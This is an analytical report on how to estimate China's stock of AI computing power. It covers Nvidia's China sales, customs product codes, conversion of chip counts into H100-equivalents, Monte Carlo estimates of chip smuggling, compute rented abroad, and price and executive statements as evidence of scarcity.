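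Sales to China are now a much smaller share of Nvidia's revenue. In the quarter to October 2026, the licensed chips made up about 2 percent of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion, which was up 103 percent from a year earlier. In the quarter to April 2025, the H20 alone made up about 10 percent. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter includes no licensed Hopper sales to China, so the share should be close to zero, even though the January rule is still in force.

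## Counting advanced AI chips by computing power

If Chinese companies imported 20,000 H200s in one month at $30,000 each, the order would cost $600 million, about 1 percent of the $56.6 billion that China spent on imported chips in May 2026. A rise of 1.2 cents in the average price of that month's chips would have increased spending by the same amount. Yet the H200s would make a large computing cluster, equal to more than 4 percent of all the AI computing power that China had legally imported by early 2026. That share is based on the estimate in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria's analysis for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

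How much computing power $600 million buys also depends on the chip model. Analysts usually compare chips with the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, so a chip that calculates half as fast counts as half an H100-equivalent. The table assumes a price of $30,000 for an H200. The B200 price of about $50,000 comes from Tom's Hardware's *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China* (2026). The H20 price is the almost $18 billion that China spent on H20s, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), divided by ChinaTalk's count of about 1.5 million units.

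| Chip | Price | Units for $600 million | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $12,000 | 50,000 | 0.15 | 7,500 |
| H200 | $30,000 | 20,000 | 1.0 | 20,000 |
| B200 | $50,000 | 12,000 | 2.5 | 30,000 |

If Chinese buyers had switched from H20s to B200s and kept spending the same amount, they would have received four times the computing power from a quarter as many chips.

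### What customs records show about servers and cards

China's chip import total may leave out the H200s altogether, because accelerators are usually shipped on circuit boards or inside servers, often eight to a server. Customs officers classify these boards and servers with computers and machinery, under chapter 84 of the Harmonized System.

The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) measures trade in AI hardware as the total for three product codes: 8471.50 for processing units, including servers; 8471.80 for other computer units, including graphics cards; and 8473.30 for computer parts. This total can be too high because the codes also cover ordinary servers and parts such as memory modules, or too low because some AI hardware falls under other codes.

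The H20 was China's most important legal accelerator, so its loss in 2025 is a good test of these codes. From May to July, when Nvidia sold none in China, China and Hong Kong imported $32.2 billion of goods under the three codes, 23 percent more than a year earlier. Imports fell 19 percent from the previous three months, but an analyst could hardly have inferred from these figures alone that H20 sales had stopped.

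The codes are better for detecting a surge in imports. Imports jumped from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, just before the U.S. government began to require a licence for the H20. Stockpiling probably explains part of the increase, but it can't easily explain all of it, because Nvidia sold only $4.6 billion of H20s in the whole quarter. Servers also cost more than the accelerators inside them, and a server that passes through Hong Kong on its way to Shenzhen may be counted twice.

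Countries also disagree about which code a product belongs to. For July 2025, the United States recorded $12.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under the three codes, and Taiwan recorded $13.3 billion of exports to the United States. But the United States put $8.9 billion of its total under 8471.50, while Taiwan put only $3.9 billion there. Comparing the two countries' records under 8471.50 alone could therefore make it look as if servers were missing when they had only been classified differently.

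Average prices are better evidence of what was shipped. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that servers imported into China from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average. That is consistent with servers containing eight B200s, which would cost $400,000 at $50,000 each. Ordinary servers cost far less. A few large systems, each with 72 accelerators, mixed with many ordinary servers could produce the same average. In either case, most of the money would have been spent on AI hardware, but the average isn't enough to determine the model or number of chips.

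Nanos and colleagues put the value of these suspicious shipments at at least $11 billion in 2026. If all of it paid for B200 servers at $400,000 each, China would have gained about 550,000 H100-equivalents. The true figure should be lower, since the codes also cover ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis sells trade data, so it has a commercial interest in their usefulness. Its article calls public trade statistics "infallible", which is doubtful because the United States and Taiwan classify servers differently.

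The article also reports that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China. That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the article notes, Chinese records go by origin and Taiwan's by destination, so legal sales through Singapore also widen the gap. Taiwan's records can mislead in the opposite direction, since anyone reading them alone would conclude that China had missed the server boom entirely. Taiwan's worldwide exports of chapter 84 goods nearly doubled in 2025, while its exports of them to China stayed at about $7.7 billion (assuming that Tom's Hardware swapped the labels of two categories, as seems likely).

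*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, makes a narrower comparison using only trade with Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 128,000 H100s at $25,000 each. Legal sales through third countries could again account for some of it, so the data are consistent with smuggling but don't prove it.

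### Converting chips into computing power

Counting computing power avoids the problems with prices and customs codes, provided that someone can find out how many chips of each model reached China. The analyst estimates the number of units of each model, multiplies it by the model's performance relative to the reference chip, and adds up the results:

computing power = sum over all models of (units × performance of the model ÷ performance of the reference chip)

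Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* measures computing power by each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations per second, as does ChinaTalk. These operations are simple calculations on low-precision numbers, which AI models can tolerate. Another possible measure is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from the memory beside it. Nvidia lists 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100, 4.0 for the H20 and 4.8 for the H200.

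The choice makes a large difference. Suppose China imports 100,000 H20s and 20,000 H200s.

| Chip | Units | Speed (H100 = 1) | Total by speed | Bandwidth (H100 = 1) | Total by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 100,000 | 0.15 | 15,000 | 1.19 | 119,000 |
| H200 | 20,000 | 1.00 | 20,000 | 1.43 | 29,000 |
| Both | 120,000 | – | 35,000 | – | 148,000 |

The same shipment is equivalent to 35,000 H100s when measured by speed and 148,000 when measured by bandwidth. The H200s account for more than half of the total by speed but a fifth by bandwidth.

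Both answers are valid because the two measures suit different work. When developers train a model, each chip does many calculations on the data it reads from memory, so calculating speed usually limits how fast training goes. When a finished model writes text, the chip has to read much of the model from memory for every few letters but does little arithmetic on it, so memory bandwidth often matters more. ChinaTalk accepts that the H20 may be better than the H100 for running models, even though it counts as only 0.15 of an H100 by computing power.

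China's legally imported H20s total about 224,000 H100-equivalents by computing speed but 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. The April 2025 ban on the H20 therefore looks like a moderate loss for training AI models but a very large one for running chatbots.

Counting units without any conversion is worse than either. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China, would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. At that ratio, fewer than 125,000 B30As would match the 1.5 million H20s that China bought.

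Peak speed also leaves out the links between chips, which limit how well thousands of them can work on one model. The H800 counts as a full H100 although Nvidia slowed its links to comply with U.S. rules. Peak speed doesn't reflect software or reliability either. These omissions probably overstate the capability of Chinese chips most, since ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether they deliver the performance their makers advertise.

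### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk's spring 2026 estimate is one of the few that cover every source. It counts chips sold to China since 2020 and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, both measured in H100-equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Unlicensed imports | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
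| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Foreign chips provide about two-thirds of the total, but legal imports provide just a sixth. Legal imports are the only part that customs and licence records could capture properly, and they are also the best documented, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the source of most of the unit counts, rates its Nvidia estimates as more reliable than those for any other designer.

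The overall range is wider than it needs to be. Its low end is roughly the sum of the four low figures, and its high end is roughly the sum of the four high ones, which would be right only if all four estimates erred in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, some should cancel out. The uncertainty would still be large, because the two least certain parts, unlicensed imports and rented computing power, make up half of the total.

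Huawei supplied about 700,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than three-quarters of the computing power of the Chinese chips and more than Nvidia legally sold to China. But TSMC made some of these chips, and many depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory, so the "Chinese chips" row overstates how much computing power China could have produced alone.

The estimate predates Nvidia's H200 sales in the quarter to October 2026. Those sales, at 80,000 to 120,000 chips, would raise China's legal imports since 2020 by about a fifth.

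Two other figures can be used to check the total. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their workloads and also arrived at about 2.8 million. He had not seen Zakaria's number, but he admits to a lot of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Each method could easily be off by half, so agreement this close must be partly luck.

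The other figure is an official one, from a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that a reader of Zakaria's article pointed out. The speech put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). An H100 performs about one petaflop on 16-bit numbers and two on 8-bit numbers, so the total equals about 1.6 million H100s if the government meant 16-bit calculations, or 0.8 million if it meant 8-bit. The higher number is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. It is unknown whether the official figure includes unlicensed chips.

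#### China's share of the world total

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ mainly in what they include. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting unlicensed imports. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, is that about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022, including Chinese chips, ended up in China, compared with 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's total of 14 percent includes rented computing power.

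These shares are fairly consistent. Five percent of a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents is 1 million. Epoch AI's central estimate for unlicensed imports would add 660,000, and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei would add about 200,000. The total is then 1.9 million, or nearly 10 percent, and another million rented abroad brings the share to almost 15 percent. ChinaTalk took many of its inputs from Epoch AI, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

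China's own production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Chinese chip output can therefore grow quickly while China's share of the world total falls. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

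### Estimating unlicensed imports

No one records unlicensed imports as such, so researchers infer the total from known cases, usually with a Monte Carlo simulation. The researcher gives each unknown quantity a plausible range. A computer then draws a value from every range, calculates a total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle result is the central estimate, and the spread shows the uncertainty.

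Grunewald and Fist published the first widely used estimate of this kind in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2025). They multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely number of chips each one sold, which gave an estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000.

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both built on that work. The table converts all three estimates into H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges for the totals.

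| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure but counted every chip as an H100. Epoch AI estimates less computing power for the same chips because CNAS assumed that about a third of them were A100s, which are slower. For 2025, the estimates differ mainly in the number of Blackwells. The estimates of total chips for both years, 378,000 and 466,000, are closer than the estimates of computing power.

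Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and blended the results. It first added up the cases in court documents and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that sum for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave 530,000. For the second estimate, it looked at sales inside China, much as CNAS had, and got 700,000.

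The first calculation depends most on the share of cases that come to light. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents remain after the discount. If investigators and journalists had found 80 percent of the trade, the total would be about 190,000. If they had found 25 percent, which is Epoch AI's central assumption, it would be 600,000, and at 10 percent it would be 1.5 million. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and there is no good way to test it.

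Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total by computing power. One is the U.S. prosecution of Supermicro employees, which concerns $2.5 billion of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the 50,000 missing chips went to China. After news of the Supermicro case broke, ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

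Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a narrower range than either gives alone. The narrower range is justified only if the methods' errors are mostly independent, but both rely on some of the same press investigations, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range. Still, the documented cases make a total close to zero very unlikely.

Nanos and colleagues give the highest recent figure, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so 1.5 gigawatts of them would match the computing power of more than 1.1 million H100s. The 1.1 million figure is above Epoch AI's central estimate but within its range, and it also covers most of 2026. Much of the evidence for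 the 1.5-gigawatt figure is private.

### Computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use foreign chips without importing them. For example, its engineers in Beijing can run computations over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data centre. Taiwan records the servers as an export to Malaysia, and the chips may belong to an American company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns such chips to the owner rather than the user.

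ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, more than they have from any other source. Zakaria calls this the most uncertain part of his total. He added up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, then applied a multiplier for unreported ones. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. He asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would tell him.

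The total supply of rentable chips limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for rent. ChinaTalk's figure would mean that Chinese companies use about a ninth of that supply. This is plausible, but the true share could be half or double that.

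Trade data can show that a country is building data centres, but not who will use them. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $3.4 million two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. That would pay for about 4,700 AI servers at $400,000 each. Some may have served Malaysian, American or Chinese customers, and others may have been re-exported.

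Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use foreign data centres to train large models, because sending data over long distances takes time. That objection seems weak, since the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre during training, and it doesn't matter if a progress report reaches an engineer a tenth of a second later. The reader who pointed out the official figure suggested a more serious obstacle, China's restrictions on sending its users' data abroad. Those would limit some training and many consumer services, but would not limit work on public text or computer code.

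Rented computing power is also easier to lose than imported chips, because a cloud provider can end a contract, while chips already in China keep working when U.S. rules change. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets its licence threshold at the equivalent of about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts "linked data centers" that share work as one, so an operator can't stay below the limit by dividing a customer's work among connected sites.

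Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have put related loans on hold. If these reports are right, Chinese companies' access began to shrink within weeks of the rule, with no change in any import figure. The rule may also give the U.S. government its first systematic record of this market, through licence applications from operators that already serve Chinese companies, whether or not it publishes the data.

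*Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, estimates that in 2027 the United States will have 6 times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use. Strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise that to 12 times. If American capacity is about the same in both cases, these three channels would supply roughly half of the computing power Chinese firms could use without those measures. That is close to ChinaTalk's breakdown, in which rented and unlicensed chips make up 52 percent. Rhodium's 2030 estimate under strict enforcement ranges from 5 to 17 times, depending almost entirely on how many chips China can make itself.

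### Prices and developers' statements as evidence

If chips are scarce in China, buyers there should pay more for them than buyers elsewhere. Epoch AI reports that unlicensed chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In two cases with figures for both original value and resale price, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a 28 percent premium, and chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, a 106 percent premium.

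Such premiums are good evidence that buyers could not get the same chips legally, but they are a poor measure of how severe the shortage was because they also cover brokers' fees and legal risk. A crackdown could raise the premium without any change in demand. The direction in which premiums move is more useful than their size. Demand for unlicensed chips seems to have fallen when Washington first relaxed its H20 restrictions in July 2025, as one would expect if buyers treated H20s as partial substitutes for them.

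Rental prices have an advantage over resale prices because they reflect what computing power is worth now, not what a buyer expects over several years. Suppose an hour on an H100 costs $2 in Virginia and $3 in Shanghai. The higher price in Shanghai suggests scarcity if both prices cover the same model, contract length and network. But if Chinese companies can rent the same chip in Malaysia for $2.20, few will pay $3 at home, and the Shanghai price will fall towards $2.20 even if no more chips enter China. A small gap may therefore mean that foreign data centres are easy to use, not that China has enough chips. Subsidised local data centres can also push prices down, particularly if their chips are too slow or too scattered for the work customers want done.

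Chinese developers have made conflicting statements about whether they have enough chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. Both may have been right, since Tencent is far larger and had built up a stockpile. But Lau also had a reason to reassure shareholders, and Liang had a reason to blame the chip ban for his models trailing American ones.

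Statements are more credible when they hurt the speaker's interests, for example when a listed company tells investors that it missed a spending target because it couldn't buy accelerators. Companies' purchases are even better evidence. A company that pays double the list price for servers that Nvidia will not service is almost certainly short of computing power, whatever its executives say in public.
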